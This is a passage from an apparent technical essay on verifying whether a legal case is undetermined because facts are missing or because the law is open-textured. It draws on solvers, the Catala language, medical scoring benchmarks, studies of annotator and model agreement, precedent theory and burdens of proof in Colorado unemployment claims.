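A fact request should name only facts that could change the verdict. With the reading held fixed, a set of missing facts settles the case if, however those facts turn out, the other missing facts cannot change the verdict. In the silent-record version, the smallest such set contains only the objection.

For a longer file, the program can test the missing facts one at a time. For each fact, it looks for a way to fill in the others so that changing this fact alone changes the verdict. If it finds one, the fact must be in the set, because otherwise two versions of the case could match on every answer given and still come out differently. If the missing facts can vary independently, the facts that pass this test are also enough to settle the verdict, and they form the only smallest set.

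This is more complicated when missing facts depend on each other. If a file gives the old wage but omits both the new wage and the percentage cut, it needs only one of the two, since the other can be calculated. The program then has to test whole sets of facts, checking for each set whether two completions of the file can agree on every fact in it and still lead to different verdicts.

A model that asks its questions one at a time may not need every fact in the set. Suppose the rule required a written objection from staff with a written contract and a spoken one from everyone else, and the file omitted the type of contract, whether the employee had objected in writing, and whether she had objected aloud. All three facts belong in the set because each could matter. But the model needs only two questions, because it can ask about the contract first and then about the kind of objection that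 contract requires.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of missing facts. Ten missing yes-or-no facts have 1,024 completions, twenty have just over a million, and thirty have more than a billion, and the program must try each completion with each reading. Missing dates and amounts of money add even more completions, because each has far more than two possible values.

A constraint solver can avoid going through the list. It searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, and either returns some or proves that none exist. Heydari and Leowald give the example of proving that a tax is never negative: the verifier asks the solver for an input that makes the tax negative, and if no such input exists, the claim holds for all inputs. The same method classifies a case with two searches:

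- Find one reading and two completions that give opposite verdicts.
- Find one completion and two readings that give opposite verdicts.

If both searches fail, the case is determined. If one succeeds, the solver returns an example that can go into the model's request or the official's referral. The readings can also span a continuous range. An encoder could define "unreasonable" as a cut larger than *t* and let *t* lie anywhere between 20% and 35%, which avoids choosing a single threshold that is not in the law. For the worker's 29% cut, the solver might return 25% and 30% as values of *t* that give opposite verdicts.

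Solvers can still be slow in the worst case, but statutes are fairly easy for them. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) tests programs written in Catala, the language for statutes described earlier. It runs a program on one set of inputs and records each condition the program checks. It then reverses one of those conditions and uses a solver to find inputs that lead down the new path. All the wages that lead down the same path need only one test. Catala programs contain no loops or recursion, which usually make this kind of search difficult. For the French housing benefit, whose code and legal text run to 19,655 lines, the tool generated 186,390 tests in under seven hours of computing time.

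That run explored a whole benefit scheme. A verifier that checks one claim starts with most of the inputs fixed, so it should have much less to search. Training would repeat that search over many cases, though. Goutagny and colleagues varied only the facts, and nobody has published comparable figures for a search that also varies how the law is read.

### A working check from medicine

Doctors use scoring systems for which checking completions takes very little computation. CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Two or more points mean high risk. A patient with an earlier stroke is at high risk even if the notes omit everything else. For a 60-year-old with high blood pressure,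 no heart failure and no earlier stroke, the answer depends on whether he has diabetes.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a test for language models. It computes the lowest possible score, S_min, by assuming that every missing item adds nothing, and the highest, S_max, by assuming that every missing item adds its full points. For a threshold *T*, the case is determinable if S_min ≥ *T* or S_max < *T*, and undeterminable if S_min < *T* ≤ S_max. Checking these two extremes is enough to cover every way of filling in the missing items, because no item can lower the score.

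The shortcut also works for any legal rule in which each missing fact can help only one side. Proof of an objection can help the worker but never hurt her, so a program can fill in all such facts in her favour, then all of them against her, and compare the two verdicts. It has to repeat this for each reading of the rule, whereas the medical scores need no repetition because their points and thresholds leave nothing to interpret.

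The test covered eight models, the newest from late 2025, and 188 cases from 16 scoring systems. Each model answered only cases from systems it had explained correctly. With complete information, accuracy was 95% to 100%, depending on the model and the prompt. On incomplete but determinable cases it was 71% to 98%, and some models abstained even though the answer was already fixed. On undeterminable cases it fell to between 9% and 75%.

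Watanabe and colleagues examined 245 wrong answers for which the models had written out their reasoning. In 186 of them, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item. Accuracy on undeterminable cases was 32% for scoring systems with more than five items and 59% for shorter ones. Prompts that encouraged caution increased both necessary and unnecessary abstentions. Knowing a rule evidently doesn't ensure that a model will check every possible value of the missing item, which is a good reason for a verifier to do that check itself instead of relying on another model's opinion. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to legal questions, but they tested it only in medicine.

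### Why existing legal languages do not supply the label

A program that treats every unstated fact as false makes the closed-world assumption. This suits a complete list such as a train timetable, where an unlisted train doesn't run, but a claimant's file is rarely complete. The assumption allows only one completion, with every unstated fact set to "no", so V cannot change with *c* and the program cannot detect factual doubt. This is why the Prolog sample code described earlier would deny the claim in the silent-record version.

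Dropping the assumption altogether would also be a mistake. No file states that the worker did not secretly own the company, and if the verifier treated every silence of that kind as a missing fact, almost no case would be determined. Writers ordinarily rely on readers to fill such things in, and *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* instructs whoever writes up a divergence to leave out facts that any reasonable reader would assume. An encoder could record, for each factual condition, whether silence means "no" or "unknown".

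Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) explain that in Catala, a yes-or-no condition defined by rules is false unless some rule makes it true, while a program stops running if it tries to read an input nobody supplied. If the person encoding the law has the program look for an objection in a list of letters, an empty list makes the condition false and the worker loses. If "objected" is instead an input that nobody filled in, the program stops without a verdict. It also stops if nobody supplies a yes or no for "unreasonable", so a verifier can't tell from the stop alone whether a fact is missing or a legal standard is unsettled.

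Catala has two built-in errors that have more to do with the law itself. It returns an empty result when there is a gap and a conflict when exceptions clash. Heydari and Leowald interpret a conflict as an ambiguity that needs open-textured resolution.

A simplified income tax from Goutagny and colleagues shows how far that interpretation works. The general rate is 20%, but households earning no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. No rule determines which exception prevails when both apply. A family with three children and an income of $9,000 meets both, so Catala reports a conflict. The tax is $900 under the low-income exception and $1,350 under the large-family exception. If each ranking of the exceptions is treated as an admissible reading, V changes with *r*, and an official would have to decide which ranking is right.

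Catala reports a conflict even when both exceptions lead to the same result. If both set the rate at 10%, the tax is $900 whichever exception ranks first, so a verifier that rewarded escalation for every conflict would reward needless escalation here. Merigoux and colleagues note that a conflict may also come from a programmer's error rather than a flaw in the law, and such an error should go to the programmer. Neither of Catala's errors would appear in the full-record pay-cut case, where the rules fit together and the doubt is about what one word means. Catala's designers built it for laws that leave little to human judgement.

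Proof-based training has a similar limit. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to label a claim "True" if the premises prove it, "False" if they prove its negation, and "Unknown" if they prove neither. The model argues for each label in turn, and Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the proofs for "True" and "False". On 1,700 problems from six logic benchmarks, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 96.5%, compared with 94.7% for the best alternative.

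The argument for "Unknown" earns no proof reward because it has no proof to check. A failed proof attempt may show only that the model is bad at finding proofs, so, as Chen and colleagues write, "two unsuccessful proof attempts do not certify Unknown". They required an accepted proof for training examples labelled "True" or "False", but not for those labelled "Unknown". They used a stronger model to help assign the "Unknown" label in datasets that lacked it.

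The test on V can directly certify that a verdict is undetermined. Two completions that fit the record but give opposite verdicts are positive evidence that the record does not settle the case, and anyone can check them by running the rule on each. Similarly, two admissible readings that give opposite verdicts on the same facts are positive evidence that the law is open-textured. *VeriLogic* labels both situations "Unknown" and does not record which one applies.

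With a fourth truth value, a verifier can distinguish conflicting evidence from insufficient evidence, but it still can't tell from that value whether the doubt is about the facts or the law. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) calls a statement "ambiguous" when there is sufficient evidence both for it and against it, and "undetermined" when there is sufficient evidence for neither. If the worker swears that she objected and her manager swears that she didn't, "objected" may be ambiguous, but the doubt is still factual and an email could resolve it.

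The existing system that comes closest to using separate marks is s(LAW). *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) applies it to secondary-school admissions in Madrid. Places there depend partly on the family's district, except in cases of *force majeure*, which the rules leave undefined. Each school may also award a few points at its discretion. Earlier encodings needed an expert to choose a single interpretation of such terms. The paper provides patterns for encoding discretion, ambiguity and incomplete information, and the resulting program returns the lawful options with a justification for each. A verifier could build on these options if it also recorded whether each rests on an assumed fact or on a choice of interpretation.

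*XAI-LAW*, the criminal-law tool described earlier, lacks that record. In its robbery example, the tool's solutions differ in how closely the victim's handbag adhered to her body, and a photograph showing a gap between the bag and her waist would rule some of them out. Because a photograph can only prove a fact, "adherence" must be partly factual, even though the tool treats it as a vague concept. A verifier with only the list of solutions could not tell whether to reward a model for asking for a photograph or for referring the case to a judge. The encoder would have to separate how tightly the victim held the bag, which a photograph may show, from the legal question of how tight a hold robbery requires.

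## How a legal term comes to be marked as open-textured

Before a program can classify a doubt as one about the facts or the law, an encoder has to mark "objected" as factual and "unreasonable" as open-textured. The encoder can have people with legal training or a language model do the marking. Both methods mark words, but a word like "unreasonable" is unsettled in some cases and clear in others. Past decisions can help tell those cases apart.

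### Asking people

In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024) tested whether people with legal training agree on which words are open-textured. Twenty of their 26 participants, all law students at Maastricht University, worked in ten pairs in the main experiment. Both members of a pair read the same extracts, about 5,000 words in total, from four European texts: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a directive on how police handle personal data, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

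A student listed a word if it could stand for more than one quantity (a "month" has 28 to 31 days), had a broad range of meanings ("appropriate"), lacked an agreed definition ("terrorism") or expressed a value ("liberty"). The student also rated each word's open texture from 1 to 5.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

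A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. When the students worked alone, the average kappa was 0.24. Each student then saw the words that only their partner had listed and chose which to add. The average rose to 0.70, which Guitton and colleagues report as high agreement, and the number of agreed words rose from 106 to 465.

The second round was almost bound to increase agreement. Students could add their partner's words, but nobody asked them to remove their own, so every change they made turned a disagreement into an agreement. To check whether students had accepted words carelessly, the researchers compared the reasons students gave in the two rounds and found similar proportions. That check is weak, because a student who accepted words too readily could still have given the usual mix of reasons.

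Guitton and colleagues defend the second round by pointing out that people encode laws in teams and have to consider each other's views. So 0.70 is a fair estimate of how far two colleagues would agree after comparing notes, but 0.24 is the better guide to whether two encoders working separately would produce the same marks.

The students agreed less about how open-textured a word was. After the second round, their ratings of the same word differed by 1.26 points on average, compared with 1.6 for two people choosing at random from five equally likely ratings.

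The instructions also told students to judge each word from the text alone, so a term counted as open-textured even if another statute defined it or judges had settled its meaning decades ago. Guitton and colleagues call this the "text level", and distinguish it from a "general level" that takes in all statutes and case law. They acknowledge that a real encoding project would probably need the general level, which would have taken much more work to test.

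The final list includes "any", "family", "month" and "young", and its words appear in about 66% of the clauses in the four texts. The words on a shorter list, made by two students and two of the researchers, appear in much the same clauses (a kappa of about 0.75), so a small team may be enough to find the clauses that need closer review. But if a verifier treated every listed word as unsettled in every case, it would reward a model for escalating questions under most of the GDPR.

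### Asking a language model

A language model can do the same work more cheaply. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, had two models, gpt-3.5-turbo and llama-2-70b-chat, look for open-textured terms in the GDPR, and asked 12 annotators to assess the output. They scored each model with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged terms that really are open-textured) and recall (the share of open-textured terms that the model flagged):

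F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.84 and llama-2-70b-chat scored 0.67. The researchers also tried four other models with six prompts, and concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo could replace or assist human annotators.

Both main models are now several generations old, and a current one might score higher. But the annotators who supplied the reference answers again agreed little about what was open-textured, so a model that matched their judgments more closely would save labour without making the marks more reliable.

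### Why marking words is too coarse

Even annotators who agreed perfectly would have trouble marking terms as open-textured, because a word can be clear in one case and doubtful in the next. *Marry Me a Little*, an essay on precision in law, gives the example of "cruel". Torturing babies for fun is plainly cruel, but people disagree about whether the death penalty is. Several countries have also had to decide whether "marriage", which seems much more precise, covers same-sex couples.

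Plain words can be just as hard to apply as "cruel". Guitton and colleagues describe a Swiss driver who stopped at a red light, unbuckled his seat belt and buckled it again. Switzerland's highest court held that he had done this "while driving". In Texas, a woman who was 34 weeks pregnant got a ticket for driving alone in a lane reserved for cars with at least two people. She argued that her unborn child counted as the second person. Few annotators would have listed "while driving" or a rule about the number of people in a car as open-textured.

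If the encoder had marked "while driving" as factual, the verifier would have rewarded a model for asking the Swiss driver what he did, which the court already knew. The verifier will also reward escalation even for the punitive cut from $35 to $5 an hour if the encoder lets the readings of "unreasonable" differ in every case.

The mark therefore has to apply to a term together with a set of facts. The test based on admissible readings already allows for this, since two readings can give the same result for one file and different results for another. But the encoder still needs a way to identify the files where the results may differ.

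### Using past decisions to rank reasons

The philosopher John Horty, building on a proposal by Grant Lamond, developed a theory of precedent that starts with the reasons for and against applying a term and treats each court decision as a ranking of those reasons. Heydari and Leowald apply it to Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. Horty's account doesn't need the core of settled meaning that Hart began with.

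Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can go fast enough to endanger pedestrians. People also ride mopeds for recreation, which counted against calling them vehicles. The court therefore ranked danger above recreation, and later courts must not reverse that ranking.

In Horty's model, an earlier decision binds a court in a new case if two conditions hold:

- The new case contains the reason that the earlier court relied on.
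- Every opposing reason in the new case was also present in the earlier case.

Applying the term is required if a court must apply it, forbidden if the court must not, and merely permitted if either answer would be consistent with the earlier decisions.

| Object | Reason to call it a vehicle | Reason not to | Calling it a vehicle is | Open texture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorized scooter | Danger to pedestrians | Recreation | Required | No |
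| Child's tricycle | None | Recreation | Forbidden | No |
| Ambulance | Danger to pedestrians | Emergency use | Permitted | Yes |

The scooter meets both conditions. It poses the danger the court relied on, and the only opposing reason is recreation, which was also present in the moped case. A court that let the scooter in would have to rank recreation above danger, contradicting the moped decision.

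The tricycle is slow and has no motor, so there is no reason to call it a vehicle. A court may apply the ban only if it has some reason to, so it may not apply it here. The result would be the same if the moped case had never happened.

The ambulance has a motor and can endanger pedestrians, but it also has an emergency use that no court has weighed against that danger. The ambulance therefore fails the second condition, so the moped decision doesn't bind the court. The court may keep the ambulance out by ranking danger above emergency use, or let it in by ranking emergency use higher.

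The encoder uses these results to determine which readings are admissible. Every admissible reading must count the scooter as a vehicle and exclude the tricycle, but readings may differ about the ambulance. So with the facts fixed, the verdict can depend on the reading only for the ambulance. A verifier that also treated "required" or "forbidden" cases as open-textured would reward a model for referring questions that the law has already settled.

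The marks also change as courts decide more cases. If a court lets the ambulance in, it ranks emergency use above danger, and a fire engine on its way to a fire must then be let in too. The encoder has to add each new ruling and run the check again, or the verifier will keep rewarding models for escalating questions that courts have settled.

### Ranking the reasons in the pay-cut case

The Colorado guidance already supplies many of the reasons an encoder would list for the pay-cut case. The worker's pay fell below the local range, which suggests the cut was unreasonable. But the employer was losing money, the cut applied to everyone in her grade, and most of her colleagues accepted it, all of which favor calling it reasonable.

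Suppose an earlier binding decision held a cut unreasonable because it left the worker below the local range, even though the employer was losing money. Under that decision, pay below the local range outweighs the employer's losses. If those losses were the only opposing reason in the new case, the adjudicator would have to find the cut unreasonable. But the new cut also applied to a whole grade, and colleagues accepted it. Neither was true in the earlier case, so the adjudicator may decide either way.

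The model should also use the comparison to narrow the question it escalates to the adjudicator. The escalation can include the finding that low pay outranks the employer's losses, and the question of whether it still does when the whole grade took the same cut and most accepted it. This is more useful than a question about whether the cut was "unreasonable", because it shows the adjudicator which part remains open.

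### What the ranking leaves to the encoder

Horty's method moves some of the judgment from marking words to listing reasons. If the encoder adds "gets in the way of people walking" as a reason to call something a vehicle, the tricycle has reasons on both sides that no court has weighed against each other, and its result changes from forbidden to permitted. If the encoder counts trivial differences, such as the scooter's colour, as reasons, almost any new case can be distinguished from an earlier decision. Someone with legal knowledge has to decide which differences matter.

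The reasons can be open-textured too. Two people might disagree about whether a scooter limited to 12 miles an hour is fast enough to endanger pedestrians. Guitton and colleagues noticed the same problem with definitions, which often contain open-textured terms themselves. Their annotators looked only at the first layer. An encoder can make some reasons more exact by stating the speed or the percentage cut, but then has to justify the number.

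The method can also mark too many cases as open. Suppose the employer who made the cut from $35 to $5 was losing money as well as punishing the worker. If no court has ranked punishment against financial losses, the method marks the case as one the adjudicator may decide either way, even though no competent adjudicator would call the cut reasonable. The encoder could add the missing ranking by hand, after checking with several adjudicators that none would disagree with it.

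The encoder should also leave out rulings that only affirmed an official's decision under a deferential standard, since the opposite answer may have been permissible too.

Heydari and Leowald expect the number of open cases to shrink as precedents accumulate. That seems likely where the same few reasons keep coming up, as they may in pay disputes. But new technology and new ways of working can bring in reasons that no court has compared. Heydari and Leowald expect rules to suit model training better than ranked reasons, so their own design represents law as rules. It therefore doesn't test how well Horty's method would work in a verifier.

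### Why disagreement among model samples is a poor substitute

Building a ranking takes expert time, so a developer may be tempted to ask a language model many times whether the pay cut was unreasonable instead. The developer would then mark the case as open-textured if the answers differ and as settled if they agree.

Some legal scholars already use repeated sampling to study the ordinary meaning of statutory terms. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether a "vehicle" includes objects such as a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard, and ran each prompt 100 times. They argue that the distribution of replies is more useful evidence of ordinary meaning than the single best reply. One could easily extend this argument and treat a wide spread of replies as evidence that the law is unsettled.

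A model's answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the law. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) took two questions that a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, had put to chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". They got contrary answers by subtly changing the wording of the questions.

That experiment used only two examples and deliberately looked for changes that would work. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 138 scenarios about insurance cover, without choosing the wording to produce a particular answer. In one, a driver's policy covers his car and any "car accessories" in it, a minor accident damages his GPS device, and the model has to say whether he is covered.

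The researchers worded each question in nine ways. For example, they swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", asked whether the driver was *not* covered, or asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that he was covered. They adjusted for the negatives, so a consistent model would give the same answer about coverage every time. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same answer under all nine wordings.

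These changes appeared almost everywhere and depended heavily on the wording. If they reflected doubt about the insurance terms, they should have been concentrated in the difficult scenarios. Four of the nine wordings, three of them using "disagree" or a negative, produced 67% of the minority answers. With the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios. A developer who sampled those models with only that question would have wrongly concluded that every scenario was settled.

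GPT-4's response to the plain question matched human answers best, but it could predict the majority answer only 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of the people asked agreed.

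Most of the 15 models were small or had received little training beyond the basic stage, because the researchers wanted to test the claim that reading huge amounts of text is enough to learn ordinary meaning. Newer models can be steadier. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when allowed to reason before answering. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* compares how three frontier models respond when legal questions are rewritten in everyday or distressed language. Robustness varied with both the model and the area of law, and was almost complete in some cases. The models received the same rewritten questions, so the differences between them can't come from the law.

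Purushothama and colleagues also cite work by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked commercial reasoning models which side should win a legal case. The same model sometimes gave different answers even when the prompt wasn't reworded. Some of those cases may have been close, but we can't tell which from the changing answers.

A developer could try to average out these effects by using many wordings and several models and counting only the disagreement that remains. This would make the result more stable but would still not show that the result measures the law. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Stein et al., 2026) uses the term "epistemic gap" for this question of whether a method measures what its users claim. In the GPT-5 follow-up, for example, the model's answers were steadier but still did not correlate well with human judgments.

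Agreement among models can also hide disagreement among people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares human and model answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less, and they appeared more favourable to governments and corporations. In the pay-cut case, models with that tendency might all call the cut reasonable, and the developer would mark an open question as settled in the employer's favour.

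*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) makes the opposing case for using models in legal interpretation. It reports that people disagree much more than models do, and that the models' answers converge across model families, settings and prompts. It also cites experiments by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, in which three models' answers were about 20 to 24 percentage points from the average human answer, while a typical person's were about 21 to 23 points from it.

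These findings are hard to reconcile with the instability that Purushothama and colleagues measured, though the two groups used different models and tasks. Even if the convergence is real, it counts against the shortcut. Someone who wants a single answer to fill a gap in a contract may welcome models that agree, but a verifier needs to detect that competent people could disagree, and it can't do that by sampling models whose answers vary less than people's.

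Model samples can still help an encoder find reasons to check. If one answer is that the cut was unreasonable because the worker's pay fell below the local range, and another is that it was reasonable because the whole grade took the same cut, the encoder can look for a decision that ranks those reasons. If a binding decision settles the question, the split was a model error and the case is not open-textured. If the encoder finds no such decision and adjudicators accept that either answer is reasonable, it can mark the case as open-textured. The encoder needs to make the same check when all the samples agree.

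## Mixed cases and other causes of an undetermined verdict

A claimant's file can lack facts while the legal standard that applies to the claim is also unsettled. These problems are hard to separate because the standard determines which missing facts are worth asking for.

### When the standard decides which facts matter

Suppose the worker objected to her pay cut and no earlier decision applies, but the file doesn't show whether the employer cut everyone in her grade or only her. This fact is irrelevant on the pay-only reading of "unreasonable", which looks only at the local pay range. It can decide the case on the loss-counting reading, under which losses excuse only a cut to the whole grade. (Assume that this reading otherwise treats pay below the local range as unreasonable.)

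If she replies that the employer cut only her pay, she is eligible under both readings and the legal doubt disappears. If the employer cut everyone's pay, the two readings still give different results and an official has to choose between them. The fact request still narrows the legal question, because the official no longer has to consider whether the employer singled her out.

A program should count a missing fact as relevant if it could change the verdict under at least one admissible reading. Even then, it will miss facts that the encoder never listed. Colorado's statute, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, names four things to consider in judging a pay cut, but officials "shall not be limited to" them. In *Rulon v. Industrial Commission* (1986), an employer had cut a worker's pay because she was undependable. Nobody had warned her that her work was unsatisfactory. The Colorado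 Court of Appeals held that this made the cut unreasonable, although warnings are not on the statute's list.

If an encoder had treated that list as complete, the verifier would have penalized a model for asking whether the worker had received a warning. The encoder can add warnings after *Rulon*, but the next case may depend on something else. The verifier could allow a general question, such as why the employer cut her pay, whenever the standard has an open-ended list of factors, but it could not check in advance whether the answer would matter.

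A 2026 workshop paper by Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh, *Identifying Semantic Gaps between Legal Case Descriptions and Logical Fact Formulas*, treats omitted facts and open-textured conditions such as "safe distance" as separate obstacles. It considers every reasonable interpretation of a case description and defines two labels for a legal condition:

- The condition is *unmentioned* if no interpretation makes it true and none makes it false.
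- The condition is *open-textured* if it is true under some interpretations and false under others.

Their example is a traffic rule for drivers who turn left from a main road into a side road. The case description concerns a tractor driver on a road 7.6 metres wide. The side-road condition is unmentioned. The main-road condition is open-textured because whether a road of that width is a "main road" depends on interpretation.

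A mixed condition can fall between these definitions. Suppose the file shows that the employer cut the whole grade but omits the employer's finances. The cut is unreasonable on the pay-only reading, but the loss-counting reading can't be applied without the accounts. "Unreasonable" is then neither unmentioned, because one reading makes it true, nor open-textured, because no reading makes it false. A program that tries each completion of the facts with each reading avoids this problem because it can report both causes for the same case.

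The "main road" example may be mixed too. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues explain its label by noting that the description gives only the road's width and that a road sign might settle the matter. They tried their labels on six German traffic cases, with three unmentioned conditions and four open-textured ones. Legal experts had not yet checked the answers.

### Why asking first usually costs less

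Now suppose the file omits whether the worker objected, and no earlier decision applies. Without an objection she loses, however an official would read "unreasonable". Suppose there is a 60% chance that she objected, a fact request costs 1 and an escalation costs 10. (The numbers are only illustrative.) The average costs are:

asking first = 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7

escalating immediately = 10

Asking first is cheaper because in 40% of cases her answer ends the matter and no official has to consider the pay cut. More generally, let *a* be the cost of asking, *e* the cost of escalating and *s* the probability that the answer settles the case. Asking first costs *a* + (1 − *s*)*e*, which is less than *e* whenever:

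*a* < *s* × *e*

In the example, asking first is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 4.

This comparison is generous to immediate escalation, because it assumes that the official's ruling always ends the case. If the official finds the cut unreasonable, somebody still has to find out whether she objected. Let *t* be the probability that the ruling settles the case by itself, and assume that the ruling doesn't depend on whether she objected. Escalating first then costs *e* + (1 − *t*)*a*, and asking first is cheaper when:

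*a* / *s* < *e* / *t*

If the official is equally likely to rule either way, *t* is 0.5 and escalating first costs 10.5 on average. The two sides of the inequality are 2.5 and 20, so asking first is clearly better.

The order matters because missing facts are common. Afane and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims. A model that escalated first would send officials many files they couldn't yet decide.

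The rule fails when a fact is too hard to obtain. The worker can say in a minute whether she objected, but finding out how every similar employer treated its staff might take a survey. Oregon's highest court made a similar distinction for unemployment hearings in *Hyde v. Employment Division* (1986). It held that when people give explanations, a hearing referee must ask them for both supporting and contradictory details, but need not seek evidence from sources not present. The referee had not asked for those details, so the court sent the case back for more evidence.

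Asking first also fails when nobody can supply the fact, perhaps because the employer has closed and its records are gone, or when the fact is irrelevant under every reading. In both cases *s* is zero, so the model spends 1 on the request and then still spends 10 on the escalation.

A question of law shared by many claims can also reverse the order. If a hundred claims depend on whether the law requires an objection at all, one ruling costing 10 might make a hundred phone calls unnecessary. If the worker urgently needs the money, a model could ask her and escalate at the same time. This would cost 11, but the official could start work before she replied.

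### How burdens of proof turn a missing fact into a decision

Sometimes nobody answers a fact request, and an official still has to decide the claim. The burden of proof determines who loses if a fact remains unproved. In *City of Arvada v. Industrial Commission* (1985), a Colorado court agreed that a claimant has the initial burden of establishing eligibility. But an employer that contests an otherwise eligible claim by alleging misconduct has to prove the misconduct.

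The same record can therefore be undetermined at intake and determined at judgment. If the record doesn't mention an objection when the worker first files her claim, someone should phone to ask whether there was one. If there is still no evidence of an objection at the final hearing, and she has the burden of proving one, she loses. A program can represent this by recording the stage of the case. At intake it tries every way of filling in the missing facts. At judgment it fills in each missing fact against the party who has the burden of proving it, which leaves only one completion.

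This also explains what went wrong when the Prolog code denied her claim because the file did not mention an objection. The code in effect applied a burden of proof before anyone had asked her. The system that Afane and colleagues built does not assume that missing information favours either party. That suits intake, but at the final hearing the court has to decide for one of them.

The encoder has to record who bears the burden of proof for each issue, because different parties can bear it within one area of law. The Vermont Department of Labor's *Burden of Proof Information* is close to the list an encoder would need. A claimant who quit must show good cause attributable to the employer, while an employer alleging gross misconduct must prove it.

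A presumption also settles a question when evidence is missing, by treating something as established until somebody disproves it. For example, according to the precedent manual of the OESC, Oklahoma's unemployment agency, the state presumes misconduct and denies benefits if a state or federal agency finds that a worker failed to meet the standards of their profession. The worker can overcome the presumption with clear and convincing evidence that the misconduct did not occur. The OESC can also decide that the failure did not amount to misconduct. A model might need to request facts about the worker's evidence and escalate the case to get the OESC's decision.

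Under Colorado law, a worker receives a full award if her employer discharged her without giving a reason to her or, when asked, to the agency. The record therefore has to show whether the agency asked. A missing reason calls for a fact request before the agency has asked, but supports an award once the employer has failed to answer.

Judges can disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In *Campbell v. Industrial Claim Appeals Office* (2003), Colorado's appeal court held that claimants alleging unsatisfactory working conditions can win without evidence about similar workers if their other evidence is sufficient, according to the Industrial Claim Appeals Office's *Law Library* (2019), a digest from the state's unemployment appeals body. A dissenting judge argued that the claimant had the burden of proof at the hearing and that the majority was wrong to suggest the employer had one. Until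 such a disagreement is settled, a fact still missing at judgment can lead to either result. The model should then escalate the question of who has the burden, because asking for the fact again would repeat a request that has already failed.

In *Chris the Crazy Trader* (2003), the Colorado Court of Appeals considered the case of a car-body repairer who quit after his employer cut his hours while giving colleagues significantly more. The digest reports that officials had no duty to investigate how other local employers treated similar workers, because the parties had to present that evidence themselves. A model helping the worker should ask him for this evidence before the hearing, since the hearing officer might not ask.

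Burdens of proof don't settle whether an open-textured standard is met. In the full-record version, the worker has proved every fact, but the adjudicator still has to decide whether the pay cut was unreasonable. An encoder could get this wrong because a phrase like Vermont's "good cause" combines what happened with a legal conclusion about it. If the encoder treated "unreasonable" as one more unproved fact, the verifier would count every open question about a pay cut as a loss for the claimant.

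### Contradictory facts

Suppose the worker and her manager give opposite accounts of whether she objected. If an encoder enters both accounts as facts, no completion agrees with the record. The program would then find no two verdicts that differ, so it would report the contradictory file as determined.

The encoder can avoid this by recording who said what and leaving "objected" as a missing fact. The program then tries both values and correctly reports factual doubt. Afane and colleagues' system also treats conflicting accounts as a gap and sends the dispute to fact-finding.

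The best response is a fact request, but asking the worker the same question again would add little. The model should ask for evidence that could show which account is right, such as an email or the name of a colleague who was in the room. If no such evidence turns up, the hearing officer has to decide whom to believe or apply the burden of proof.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues use the label "contradicted" differently, for a condition that the description clearly rules out. For instance, the rule covers only left turns, but the tractor driver wanted to turn right. Such a condition is settled, so it gives a model no reason to abstain.

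### Conflicting and silent rules

The objection requirement in the running example may involve a conflict. It comes from Colorado's internal guidance, while the statutory paragraph on pay cuts doesn't mention an objection. *Musgrave* (1986), which is in the appeals office's digest, held that a worker can still receive benefits after a substantial change in working conditions even if she didn't tell her employer she was dissatisfied. She may lose them if she accepts the change and quits later.

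*Musgrave* concerned working conditions rather than pay, so it may not apply here. But if the worker never objected, the guidance supports a denial, while an argument from *Musgrave* supports an award as long as she didn't accept the new wage. Quitting within a week suggests that she didn't accept it. More facts about the pay cut would not establish whether the guidance or the argument should prevail. The model should cite both and escalate the question to somebody with authority over the agency's guidance, because an adjudicator's decision on one claim would settle only that claim.

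When no specific rule covers a case, the model should check for a general one before reporting a gap in the law. *Santa Fe Energy Co. v. Baca* (1983), also in the digest, allows an award to a claimant who was not at fault, even if none of the statute's specific grounds applies. A verifier that encoded only those grounds could report a gap where none exists. If there is no general rule either, the model should escalate and explain which situation the rules don't cover.

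### Legal authority the model was not given

In the silent-record version, a binding decision has already held that a pay cut like the worker's is unreasonable. Suppose the verifier contains that decision but the model isn't given it. "Unreasonable" then appears open-textured from the materials the model has, although the law has settled the point. The model should search for decisions on similar pay cuts before it requests a ruling from an official.

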